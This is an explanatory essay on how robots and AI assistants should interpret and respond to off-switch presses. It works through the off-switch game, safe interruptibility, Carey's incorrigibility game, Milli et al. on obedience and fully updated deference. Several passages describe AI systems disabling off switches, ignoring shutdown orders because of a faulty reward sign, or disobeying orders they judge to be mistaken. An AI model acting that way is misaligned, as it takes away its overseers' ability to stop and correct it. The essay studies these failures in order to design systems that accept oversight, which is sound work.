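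The last three groups make up 19 percent of the interruptions, and they are weak evidence of whether the program's plan was good when the person approved it. Claude itself classified the reasons, and Anthropic could not check the underlying conversations by hand. Interrupting a coding session is different from shutting down a robot, so a designer should treat these figures as a reason to measure the rate for robots in the home, not as an estimate of it.

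To include unrelated stops in the model, let u be the share of trips that someone stops for such a reason. Then

P(stop | r) = u + (1 − u) × P(off | r)

where P(off | r) comes from the Boltzmann formula. In the three-option rug example with u = 0.1, a stop has a probability of 0.18 under A (the rug does not matter), 0.33 under B and 0.81 under C. Multiplying by the priors and rescaling gives 0.46, 0.24 and 0.29. The table shows how the result depends on u.

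| Trips stopped for unrelated reasons | Unrelated share of all stops | A, B, C after a stop | Value of the detour | Best act on the next errand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.33, 0.27, 0.41 | −0.22 | Stay off |
| 5% | 21% | 0.41, 0.25, 0.34 | −0.02 | Stay off |
| 10% | 36% | 0.46, 0.24, 0.29 | +0.12 | Take the detour |
| 30% | 69% | 0.58, 0.22, 0.20 | +0.41 | Take the detour |
| 50% | 84% | 0.64, 0.21, 0.15 | +0.55 | Cross the rug |

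(Some rows do not add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.)

The robot's best act changes from staying off to taking the detour once the rate rises above about 6 percent. A designer who guesses 5 percent when the true rate is 10 percent would make the robot give up an errand still worth trying.

That mistake can also be hard to reverse, because a robot that never sets out gets no more feedback about the errand, while one that takes the detour does. Suppose the robot taking the detour starts from the 10 percent row, and she can only press the switch or do nothing along the way. If she is watching and lets it finish, the probability of C falls from 0.29 to 0.06.

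Unrelated stops also limit what a robot can conclude from a very reliable person. On the three-option list, a stop by someone who never errs made the robot certain of C, that nobody wanted coffee. If 10 percent of trips end for unrelated reasons, the robot assigns C a probability of only 0.53 after the same stop.

The robot can often do better than using a single average rate for stops made for unrelated reasons. If the person stops the robot to answer the door 80 percent of the time when the bell rings during an errand, a stop just after the bell gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.68, 0.20 and 0.11. The robot learns almost nothing from that stop and crosses the rug next time. If only 2 percent of trips on a quiet morning end for unrelated reasons, a stop gives probabilities of 0.36, 0.26 and 0.38, and the robot does best to stay off the rug. A microphone that can recognise a doorbell may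 therefore improve the inference more than a better estimate of β would.

### Keeping stops out of what the robot learns

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) give the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and someone then has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it earns nothing for that trip. Outdoor trips therefore earn only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owners stopped it only to keep it dry and still want the boxes from outside.

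Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, during which it follows a substitute policy such as "stand still". They call a learning method safely interruptible if, in the long run, the robot's own policy becomes as good as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They want the robot to learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them.

Whether a method has this property can depend on one term in its update. Q-learning and Sarsa are standard reinforcement learning methods that estimate the value Q of each action in each situation. After an action that earns reward r and leads to situation s′, they move the estimate towards these targets:

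- Q-learning: r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a_next)

Here γ discounts future reward. Q-learning uses the best action available in s′, while Sarsa uses a_next, the action the robot actually takes there. Suppose that carrying on from the hall has value 1, standing in the hall has value 0, and people stop the robot there on half its visits. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, entering the hall has value 0.9 under Q-learning but 0.45 under Sarsa, so a robot using Sarsa would choose another route with value 0.6. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. To repair Sarsa, they replace a_next in the target with an action drawn from the robot's own policy.

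The proofs may not hold for an off switch that always works, because a robot that is always stopped in some situation may never try the actions it needs to learn about there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the robot obey a press with a probability θ that starts below 1 and rises towards it. One schedule they allow is θ = 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of visits to the situation and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the robot would have a one in ten chance of ignoring a press on its hundredth visit. A smaller c lowers that chance, but if every press must work from the start, the guarantee no longer holds in situations where people always stop the robot.

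They also leave scheduled stops as an open problem. A robot that knows an engineer will switch it off at 2 a.m. shouldn't resist the shutdown, but it should avoid starting a delivery at 1:59 a.m.

This approach relies on a correct reward function, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a switch-off as evidence about what that function should be. In the rug example, the two approaches do well in different cases. The table shows how much the robot's next errand is worth to the person after she has stopped the robot once, if she doesn't intervene again.

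| How the robot treats the stop | Next act | If A is true | If B is true | If C is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns nothing from it | Crosses the rug | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| Assumes it concerned the plan | Stays off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Allows for 10% unrelated stops | Takes the detour | +1 | +1 | −2 |

A robot that learns nothing from being stopped is right to carry on when the cause was a doorbell, but someone who wants a clean rug has to stop it every morning. A robot that treats every stop as disapproval of its errand avoids harm but also gives up errands that people want. Allowing for unrelated stops is the best single policy here on average, though the robot still runs an unwanted errand if C is true.

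Many training systems learn from stops in a third way, without inferring why the supervisor intervened. In *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019), a training episode ends with no further reward when a supervisor presses an emergency stop. The learner then spends less time exploring states that a competent robot rarely visits, and in some of the paper's tests it learned about ten times faster or better. The paper also bounds the reward lost to mistaken stops. Suppose the stops close off certain states, and the expert's probabilities of visiting each of them during an episode add up to ξ. If each of the H steps earns at most 1, the best policy that avoids those states earns at most ξ × H less than the expert.

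For a 20-step errand with ξ = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2 out of a possible 20. But if accidental stops close off a hall that the expert always uses, ξ is at least 1, and the bound no longer rules out losing all 20. Accidental stops can therefore do much more harm on the main route than in places the expert rarely visits.

Designers can introduce this kind of learning unintentionally. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that rules for ending an episode, such as when a simulated robot falls over, carried information about the task even when the learner couldn't see the reward. The researchers removed all variable-length episodes to test what the learner could pick up from human preferences alone.

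A designer can combine the two main approaches by letting a stop affect the robot's beliefs about the reward function while keeping the lost time out of its estimates of each route's value. This prevents the robot from counting the same stop twice, as evidence that the person disliked the plan and as a trip that earned no reward. It also keeps a stop to answer the door from making the hall look like a bad route, while still letting the robot learn from a stop at the rug what the person wants it to do around rugs.

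### Obeying a stop without learning from it

Whether the robot should obey a stop is a separate question from what it should learn from it. If the person stops the robot so that she can answer the door, it should halt at once and learn nothing about rugs. If she presses the switch just too late to keep its wheels off the rug, the press doesn't prevent the harm, but it is still good evidence about rugs that the robot can use next time.

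The "best act" columns above therefore apply to the next errand, after someone has restarted the robot. A robot that has just received a shutdown signal should not start the detour, even if it calculates that the detour is worth +0.12. It could easily be wrong about u or β, and the person may have stopped it for a reason that is not among its hypotheses, so some designs make the robot halt regardless of what it infers.

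Treating whether to stop and what to learn from a stop signal as separate questions also makes it safer to discount unreliable signals. A designer may decide that a bored child's button presses should have almost no effect on the robot's beliefs. If the weight given to those presses also determined whether the robot stopped, the child couldn't stop it when it was about to run over her foot.

### What to record at a stop

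A log entry that gives only the time of a stop is consistent with every row of the table on unrelated stops. The designer also needs the robot's position and planned path for the grounding, and several facts about the person.

If the robot knows who pressed the switch, it can keep separate estimates for each member of the household. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the child could hardly tell whether anything was wrong with the driving. If the robot can't tell who pressed the switch, it should average over the people who could have.

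It also helps to know what the person could see. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot could know someone's preferences exactly and still be about to do something disastrous because it lacks a fact she has. If she stopped the robot because she had just noticed wet varnish beyond the rug, it should update its map of the floor that day, not its beliefs about the reward function. The log should include what was in her line of sight and whether the robot had displayed its route.

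The choice set depends on which controls the person could use. The log should record whether she could have pushed the robot, whether a controller was within reach, and whether she had ever used either. The number of stops also depends on how people supervise. Anthropic found that people new to Claude Code interrupted it in about 5 percent of turns and experienced users in about 9 percent. New users more often approved each action in advance, so they had less need to interrupt. A designer who compared only the number of stops might conclude that the experienced users were less satisfied.

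If the press doesn't make the person's reason clear, the robot can ask for it. When she restarts the robot, it could offer a short list: wrong route, errand not wanted, something else came up, or pressed by accident. Suppose that after a stop, people who want a clean rug pick "wrong route" 90% of the time, and people who don't want the coffee pick it 10% of the time. Picking "wrong route" then multiplies the odds of B against C by nine, from slightly below even to more than seven to one. The answer is also a choice, so the designer has to allow for people who tap the first item just to get the robot moving again.

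Answering should be optional, and the robot should log a missing reason as missing instead of filling in its best guess. It should also keep the original entry after updating its beliefs, so that it can repeat the inference if the designer later discovers, for example, that a third of all stops followed the doorbell.

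## Deciding whether to wait for the person's decision

An off switch protects a person only if the robot leaves the switch working and gives her time to use it. Designers therefore want to know when a robot that is trying to serve someone does better by announcing its plan and waiting for her answer.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this question with a game between one person and one robot. They were concerned about machines with fixed goals because almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep itself running. They quote Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

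The robot moves first. It can act at once on a plan worth U to the person, propose the plan and wait for her answer, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. Acting at once includes disabling the off switch. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

The game has only one plan, so this example leaves out the detour and uses crossing the rug as the plan. Crossing is worth +2 under hypothesis A (the rug does not matter) and −2 under B (the rug must stay clean) and C (the errand is unwanted). With the usual priors, U is +2 with probability 0.7 and −2 with probability 0.3, so acting at once is worth 0.8 on average.

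A robot that treats the person's answer as a random event gains nothing by waiting, because under that assumption she allows good and bad plans equally often. If she allowed the rug plan 90 percent of the time whatever she wanted, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, less than the 0.8 from acting.

### Why a good judge is worth waiting for

Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows a plan worth U. Waiting is then worth E[π(U) × U], where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. The gain from waiting, Δ, is the difference between this and the better of the other two options:

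Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Subtracting the larger of two numbers gives the smaller of two differences, so the same gain can be written as

Δ = min( E[−U × (1 − π(U))], E[U × π(U)] )

The first term compares waiting with acting. The outcomes differ only when the person stops the plan, which changes her payoff by −U. The second term compares waiting with switching off. Those outcomes differ only when she allows the plan and gets U.

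A perfectly rational person allows every plan with U of at least 0 and stops every plan with U below 0. The two terms become

- P(U < 0) × the average loss from a bad plan
- P(U > 0) × the average benefit from a good plan

Neither term can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad, both terms are positive and waiting is strictly the best option. This is Theorem 1 of the paper. For the rug plan, the terms are 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, so the robot gains 0.6 by waiting.

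The theorem holds however confident the robot is, but the gain from waiting shrinks as confidence grows. A robot that is 99 percent sure about the rug gains only 0.02. A robot that is completely sure gains nothing, and it expects to lose by waiting if there is any chance that the person will answer wrongly.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the standard decision-theory theorem that free information never has negative expected value to someone who can act on it. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions whether this holds for every AI agent, because some agents might not value learning and others might not learn what people actually prefer.

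### How good the judge has to be

Real people make mistakes. Suppose the person gives the right answer about the rug plan with probability q, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.7 × 2 × q − 0.3 × 2 × (1 − q) = 2q − 0.6

This is more than 0.8 only if q is above 0.7, the robot's confidence in its plan, so the robot should wait only for someone who is more likely to be right than it is.

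| The person | Probability of a right answer | Value of waiting | Gain over acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 1 | 1.40 | +0.60 |
| Boltzmann model, β = 1 | 0.88 | 1.16 | +0.36 |
| Boltzmann model, β = 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Coin-flipper | 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.40 |

The match between the threshold and the robot's confidence depends on equal stakes. In general, suppose a plan has probability P of bringing a benefit G and otherwise does damage L. Waiting beats both alternatives if q is greater than

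max(P × G, (1 − P) × L) / (P × G + (1 − P) × L)

If crossing the wrong rug did 4 points of damage instead of 2, the threshold would fall from 0.7 to 0.54, because stopping the robot would prevent more damage. With 1 point of damage, it would rise to 0.82. If the rug were an heirloom and the damage were 20 points, the threshold would also be high, at 0.81. In that case the robot would stay off the rug if it didn't wait for the person, and a wrong answer from the person could let it ruin the rug. The threshold is lowest when the robot's expected benefit and expected damage are about equal.

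The threshold also moves as the robot learns. If the person could only press "off" or do nothing, one stop lowers the probability of A to 0.24. On the next errand, crossing the rug at once would be worth −1.04, so staying off would be better. But if the person follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, proposing to cross and waiting for her decision is worth 0.24, because she would probably refuse if she minded. A robot that can ask therefore doesn't have to give up the plan for good after one stop.

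### When the robot's belief is a bell curve

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also work out the gain for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². The variance measures how unsure the robot is. Their Theorem 2 is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

C is a correction, where the person overrides what the robot would have done by itself. If μ is positive, the robot would have acted, so the person corrects it by pressing the switch. If μ is negative, the robot would have switched itself off, so the person corrects it by allowing it to go ahead.

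The second term, |μ| × P(C), is the expected loss from corrections if they were independent of U. Each correction, like a lightning strike, would then replace an option with one that is worse by |μ| on average.

The first term measures how closely the person's answers follow U. The slope π′(U) is how much more likely she is to allow a plan when it gets slightly better. If she answers at random, the slope is 0 and only the cost remains. The slope is multiplied by σ², so a responsive person is worth more to a robot that is more uncertain.

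The formula follows from a property of the normal distribution. For any smooth function f,

E[U × f(U)] = μ × E[f(U)] + σ² × E[f′(U)]

When μ is positive, the gain is −E[U × (1 − π(U))]. Substituting f = 1 − π into the property turns this into −μ × E[1 − π(U)] + σ² × E[π′(U)], where E[1 − π(U)] is the probability of a correction. When μ is negative, the same steps work with f = π.

For a Boltzmann person, the paper divides U by its β, so a small β there means a reliable person. In the convention used here, β multiplies U:

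π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × U))

The slope is then β × π(U) × (1 − π(U)). The factor π × (1 − π) is largest when her answer is hard to predict and close to 0 when she nearly always gives the same answer. Someone who refuses almost everything therefore gives the robot little reason to ask, even if her few approvals are well chosen.

The rug plan has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 3.36. The table applies Theorem 2 to a normal belief with the same mean and variance.

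| The person | Benefit from her responding to U | Cost of corrections if random | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipper, β = 0 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.37 | −0.21 |
| β = 1 | 0.51 | 0.30 | +0.21 |
| Perfect judge | 0.66 | 0.27 | +0.40 |

(The last row does not subtract exactly because of rounding.)

The gains for the last two people are smaller than the 0.36 and 0.60 for the original rug plan. A bell curve includes many plans that are only slightly bad, and stopping those saves little. A designer who knows only the mean and variance of the robot's belief can therefore estimate the gain only roughly.

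### The cost of too much doubt

Doubt about U makes a robot more willing to wait, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated the downside of building in as much doubt as possible. They imagine a designer who sells robots to many customers and knows how U varies among them. Each customer gives the robot a noisy indication of her own U, and the designer can make the robot more doubtful by having it treat these indications as noisier than they are.

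On average, customers got the most value when the robot was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Further uncertainty gave the robot more reason to wait but reduced the value customers got.

In the rug plan, suppose the person answers correctly 80 percent of the time and the evidence supports 90 percent confidence that she doesn't mind the rug. Acting is then worth 1.6 points and waiting is worth 1.4. If the designer has capped the robot's confidence at 70 percent, it calculates 0.8 for acting and 1.0 for waiting, so it waits and loses her 0.2 points per errand. If the evidence supports only 70 percent confidence but the robot is 90 percent confident, it acts when it should have waited, which also loses her 0.2 points per errand.

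A person can put up with a robot that asks too often, or switch it off, but she may have no way to correct an overconfident robot that never asks. When the designer can't tell which error is more likely, this is a reason to make the robot less certain, though not without limit.

The loss from extra doubt grew faster when the robot had more plans to choose from. The person in this game can refuse a plan but can't suggest a better one. A robot that disregards good evidence for the detour might propose crossing the rug. A person who wants a clean rug would refuse and get 0 points instead of the detour's 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that giving a robot a reason to accept oversight may be harder as its decisions become more complex.

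### People who make different kinds of mistake

The threshold q rests on the assumption that the person is equally good at recognising good and bad plans. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops this assumption, along with the normal distribution and the Boltzmann model. It treats a mistake as the choice of someone with exactly opposite preferences, and chance determines whether the robot faces the person or her opposite. The standard tools for analysing games between rational players then apply.

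They reduce the robot's decision to five numbers:

- P, the probability that the plan is good
- G, the average benefit of a good plan
- L, the average damage from a bad plan
- a_good, the probability that the person allows a good plan
- a_bad, the probability that she allows a bad plan

Waiting is then worth

P × a_good × G − (1 − P) × a_bad × L

The robot should wait for the person's decision if the harm the person would prevent by stopping bad plans is greater than the benefit lost when they stop good ones by mistake.

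Two hypothetical people each judge the rug plan correctly 79 percent of the time. The cautious one stops every bad plan but also 30 percent of good ones. The permissive one allows every good plan but also 70 percent of bad ones. The table shows different levels of damage from crossing the rug when it should stay clean or when the errand is unwanted.

| Option | Damage of 1 | Damage of 2 | Damage of 4 |
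|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Wait for the cautious person | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Wait for the permissive person | 1.19 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

When the stakes are equal, the robot can treat the two people alike. When damage is slight, it should wait for the permissive person but not for the cautious one, because her needless refusals lose more value than her correct refusals save. When damage is severe, waiting for the cautious person is worth much more than waiting for the permissive one. A designer who measures only how often each person is right will miss this difference, so a calibration test should count wrongful stops and wrongful approvals separately.

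The formula from Wängberg and colleagues multiplies averages, so it is exact only if a person's chance of misjudging a good plan doesn't depend on how good the plan is, and likewise for bad plans, although they present the result as covering any belief and any pattern of mistakes. Suppose half of the good plans are worth 0.2 and half are worth 3.8, and a person wrongly stops 60 percent of the minor ones but none of the valuable ones. Good plans have an average benefit of 2 and she allows 70 percent of them, so the formula gives 1.4 as the average value of her answer to a good plan, but the true figure is 1.94. Because a Boltzmann person makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake, the formula tends to undervalue waiting for her.

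### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Theorem 1 requires the person to know U. In practice, she may know what she wants but not what the robot's sensors have picked up, so she can reason perfectly and still give the wrong answer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the game to cover this case. Each player sees only part of the situation, and both want to maximize the same payoff. Both also know how the game works, including what the other player can and can't see.

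In one example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the payoff from running the code, and not running it has a payoff of 0.

| Her operating system | Legacy code, made for 1.0 | Modern code, made for 2.0 |
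|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code and can't explain which kind of code it has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so a rational person refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth +2 on average, so she approves. Over the four combinations, the average payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

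The assistant does better by running legacy code at once and asking only about modern code. When asked, the person still refuses on 1.0 and approves on 2.0, and the average payoff rises to (3 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that the pair cannot achieve a higher average.

Asking about legacy code is worse than running it at once, because the person gives the wrong answer in both cases. She refuses on 1.0, where the code would work, and approves on 2.0, where it would fail. She decides by the average payoff over what she can't see, and that average is misleading for legacy code. Asking is therefore worth −0.5 on average, while running the code at once is worth +1.

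The decision is simpler in two special cases, where either the robot or the person has no relevant private information. If the robot knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't, it can always wait and still get the best possible payoff. This generalises the original game, in which only the person had private information. If the person knows nothing relevant that the robot doesn't, the pair can get the best possible payoff with a robot that never waits.

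Garber and colleagues prove that a robot doesn't always wait more as the person learns more. In a variant of the file example, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B.

| Her operating system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version, she refuses on 1.0 and 1.1 and approves on 2.0. The assistant's best policy is then to always ask, which gives an average payoff of 1. If she can see the full version number, the assistant's best policy is to run type A code at once and ask about type B. She approves on 1.1 and 2.0, and the average payoff rises to 4/3. With the extra digit, the pair can run the code in every case except the crash worth −5, but only if the assistant stops asking about type A. If it still always asked, the average payoff would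 be 7/6.

Giving the robot less information can also make it wait less. In another example, an assistant offers to fix bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. If the assistant can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, its best policy is to ask when there are few or some. If it can't distinguish "some" from "many", its best policy is to ask only when there are few. A designer therefore can't rely on limiting what the robot observes to make it defer.

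### How a few messages can reduce waiting

In the file example, the assistant could solve the problem by naming the type of code when it asks. The person would then approve exactly the two combinations that work, and always asking would be worth 2, more than 1.75. Whenever the robot can tell the person everything it has seen, always waiting is among the best policies.

Garber and colleagues prove that more communication can't lower the best achievable payoff, because the players could ignore any extra messages and carry on as before. But if the robot can pass on only part of what it has seen, the best policy may have it wait less than it would with no messages.

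An example adapted from their appendix shows how this happens. A robot has loaded one of three detergents and is ready to wash a rug. It knows which detergent it has, and the person knows what the rug is made of. All twelve combinations of detergent and rug material are equally likely, and leaving the rug unwashed is worth 0.

| Rug | Detergent 1 | Detergent 2 | Detergent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wool | +5 | −10 | −2 |
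| Silk | −10 | +5 | −2 |
| Cotton | −10 | −10 | +3 |
| Synthetic | +10 | +10 | +10 |

(With the payoffs in the original appendix, a policy of always waiting would tie for best in the middle case below, so this table changes three of them. The story about rugs is also new.)

| What the robot can tell her | Best policy | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always wait. She approves only if the rug is synthetic. | 2.50 |
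| One of two messages | Wait with detergents 1 and 2 and say which. Wash at once with detergent 3. | 3.25 |
| One of three messages | Always wait and name the detergent. | 3.58 |

The robot has only two messages, so it can't give each of the three detergents its own. If it always waited for the person's decision, it would have to use the same message for two of them, and the best average payoff would be 3.17. It does slightly better by using its messages only for detergents 1 and 2, which ruin most rugs when the person doesn't know which one is loaded. Detergent 3 does little harm on the wrong rug, so the robot can use it without asking.

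Without messages, a similar policy would be worth only 2.42, because the person couldn't tell detergent 1 from detergent 2. The messages make her answers about those two much more useful, and the robot gets the full benefit by not asking about the third. Garber and colleagues show that one extra message can make a robot that always waited wait with a probability arbitrarily close to zero.

A robot with two warning lights could therefore ask the person less often than a robot with none. If always asking matters for safety, the designer should make asking a fixed rule and then add messages. These can only improve the person's decisions, provided she understands them and uses them well.

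That last condition can fail, because people may not draw any conclusion from the fact that a robot has asked. Garber and colleagues also analyse a person who decides using only her own information and infers nothing from the robot's decision to wait. Giving such a person more information can lower the payoff. In one example, it falls from 1/2 to 1/3 because she now refuses a plan that the robot would have proposed only when it was good. The file example doesn't have this weakness, since the person gives the same answers whether or not she draws conclusions from being asked.

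All of these robots serve the person's payoff as well as they can, so declining to wait isn't a fault in itself. It becomes dangerous if the payoff in the model leaves out something she cares about, which can happen when the designer specifies the wrong set of possible reward functions. The examples show that a robot can decline to wait, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often this happens in practice. They also assume a single decision, a rational person and an answer that doesn't reduce the payoff.

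### When asking has a cost

Answering a robot interrupts a person's work, which is a small loss each time. If that loss is k points, waiting makes sense only if it gains more than k. For the rug plan and a person with β = 1, k can be at most 0.36. If the robot is 95 percent sure of its plan, waiting for even a perfect judge adds only 0.1. Garber and colleagues credit a 2022 analysis by Freedman and Gleave with showing that the main results of the off-switch game depend on the person losing nothing by giving feedback.

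*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to a series of situations. The robot learns from rewards when asking is worthwhile and when it can act without interrupting the person. In the original game, by contrast, its reason to ask came from doubt about the person's reward function.

A penalty for asking can be especially harmful when the robot knows about a danger that the person can't see. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the stack will probably fall. The operator values the grab at +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a hazard, so she expects the grab to be worth 0.7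 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49.

If the robot asks and the person learns nothing from the request, she will approve. Asking would then carry a penalty of 100 without changing the outcome, so the robot acts without asking, and the stack comes down. The robot in this model can only act or ask. If it could also switch itself off, as in the off-switch game, it would have another way to avoid the accident.

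The result changes if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator then stops the grab whenever the robot asks. The robot initially assumes only a 50 percent chance that she has these values, so it counts half of the 840 points saved and subtracts 100 points for asking. Since a hazard is present 30 percent of the time, this arrangement is worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 points more on average than always acting.

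In Tong's model, the operator doesn't yet know whether the robot has asked when she decides whether she is willing to step in. Over repeated rounds, she can learn from accidents, near misses or the robot's requests that its proposals are sometimes hazardous, but a request affects her willingness to step in only from the next round. A real robot could avoid that delay by showing her the bracket when it asks.

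## When the robot's model is wrong

A robot waits for a person's decision because her answer could stop it from carrying out a plan that is bad under some of the reward functions on its list of possibilities. A single error in that list can remove the robot's reason to wait.

Suppose a programmer enters the value of crossing the rug as +2 instead of −2 under hypotheses B (the rug must stay clean) and C (the errand is unwanted). Crossing now looks good under every hypothesis. If the person follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the robot expects her to stop 12 percent of crossings and considers every such stop a mistake. It values acting at 2 and waiting at 1.76, so it expects to gain by disabling the switch. With the correct signs, acting is worth 0.8 and waiting is worth 1.16, so the robot would do better to wait.

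### A stop that the robot ignores

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built a small game around this kind of mistake. (CIRL is another name for the assistance game.) The robot can take a safe act worth 1 or a risky act worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky act is worth 2 to her if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1.

In one game in ten, a sign error gives the robot 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot then values the risky act at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes the risky act whatever it believes about θ and whatever the person orders. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5 percent of games, which contributes −2.5 to the average. All the other games can add at most 1.45, so the person loses on average however well she chooses her orders.

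Carey then adds a shutdown order that the person can give before the risky act does its damage. The order has no effect if the robot decides for itself whether to obey. Shutting down is worth 0 and is never the best option under the faulty reward function, so the robot treats the order as one of the rare random mistakes it expects from people.

The theorems about waiting don't cover this robot because they assume that its probabilities are right. Carey points out that a faulty prior causes the same problem. If the coffee robot starts by giving B and C a probability of zero, Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by another number at every stop. The result is always zero, so the robot never learns that the rug matters.

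### When an inferring robot beats an obedient one

A robot that always obeyed would avoid these losses, but it would also carry out every mistaken order. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied this trade-off with a person who orders an action at each step and a robot that can disobey. They prove that a robot with a correct model, acting on everything it has learned from past orders, never does worse on average than an obedient one. It does equally well only if the person never makes a mistake.

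Suppose that on each errand the person orders the coffee robot either to cross the rug or to stay off it, and that she gives the right order 88 percent of the time. Her wishes don't change, and there is no detour. The table gives the average value of each errand.

| Errand | Robot that always obeys | Robot that learns from all her orders so far |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Second | 1.16 | 1.25 |
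| Third | 1.16 | 1.32 |
| After very many | 1.16 | 1.40 |

All the extra value comes from the robot disobeying. If she says "cross" on Monday and "stay off" on Tuesday, the two orders cancel, the probability of A (the rug does not matter) returns to 0.7, and the robot crosses despite her Tuesday order. Milli and colleagues found that a less reliable person eventually gains more from such a robot, though the robot takes longer to learn what she wants.

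The result reverses when the robot's model has no feature for something the person cares about. Suppose the robot has no feature for rugs and learns only whether she wants it to take the short route. She approves three times on bare floors, then says "stay off" at a rug. The robot treats this as a slip, remains 99 percent sure that she wants the short route, and drives over the rug, whereas an obedient robot would have stayed off.

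In simulations with ten actions and ten features, robots with missing features disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than obedient robots. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than obedient robots and eventually performed as well as possible. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

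They also compare two ways of learning. One robot averages over its beliefs about the weights, which is the best policy when its model is right. The other acts on the single set of weights that best fits the orders. A wrong β changes the averaging robot's behaviour, because β determines how far an order outweighs the prior. The second robot acts just as it would with the right β, because a wrong β only rescales the best-fitting weights.

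### A test for when to fall back on obedience

The robot that uses the best fit also follows a person's first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best one, but occasionally no weights would. Suppose standing still scores (0, 0) on two features, and the robot's two other actions score (−1, −1) and (1, 1). Whatever the weights, one of the other actions is at least as good as standing still, so the robot's model gives it no good reason to obey an order to stand still.

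Milli and colleagues use this to detect missing features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, which lasts ten orders in their simulation. For each order, it fits the weights to that order alone, as if it were the first, and checks whether those weights would have led it to obey. With the right features, they nearly always should. If they do so too rarely, the robot gives up on inference and keeps obeying. In the simulation, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

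Because the test checks each order separately, it can miss contradictions between orders. In the rug example, if the robot's model has no rug feature, "cross" makes sense if the person likes the short route, and "stay off" makes sense if she doesn't. Both orders pass the test, and the robot then ignores her at the next rug. A designer could also test whether one set of weights explains all the orders.

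Carey describes a failure that both tests would miss. Suppose the robot's software gives "shut down" and "mute the speaker" the same label and always carries out the second. Whenever the person orders a shutdown, the robot records that it predicted the order perfectly. After the initial period it relies on its own judgement, and it never shuts down.

### Once the robot has learned all it can

Even a robot with a correct model has less reason to wait as it learns. If the coffee robot waits once and the person lets it cross, the probability of A rises from 0.7 to 0.95. Because she is right only 88 percent of the time, acting on the next errand is worth 1.78 and waiting 1.65, so this one approval removes the immediate benefit of waiting.

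Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that this undermines the whole approach, an objection known as the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that assigns equal probability to three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer rushes to switch it off.

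That leaves red paperclips and yellow staples. The AI can guess, with an even chance of being right, or make half of each and get half the possible value. Letting people switch it off is better if they would then achieve more than half of that value by themselves. So far, this supports the case for assistance games.

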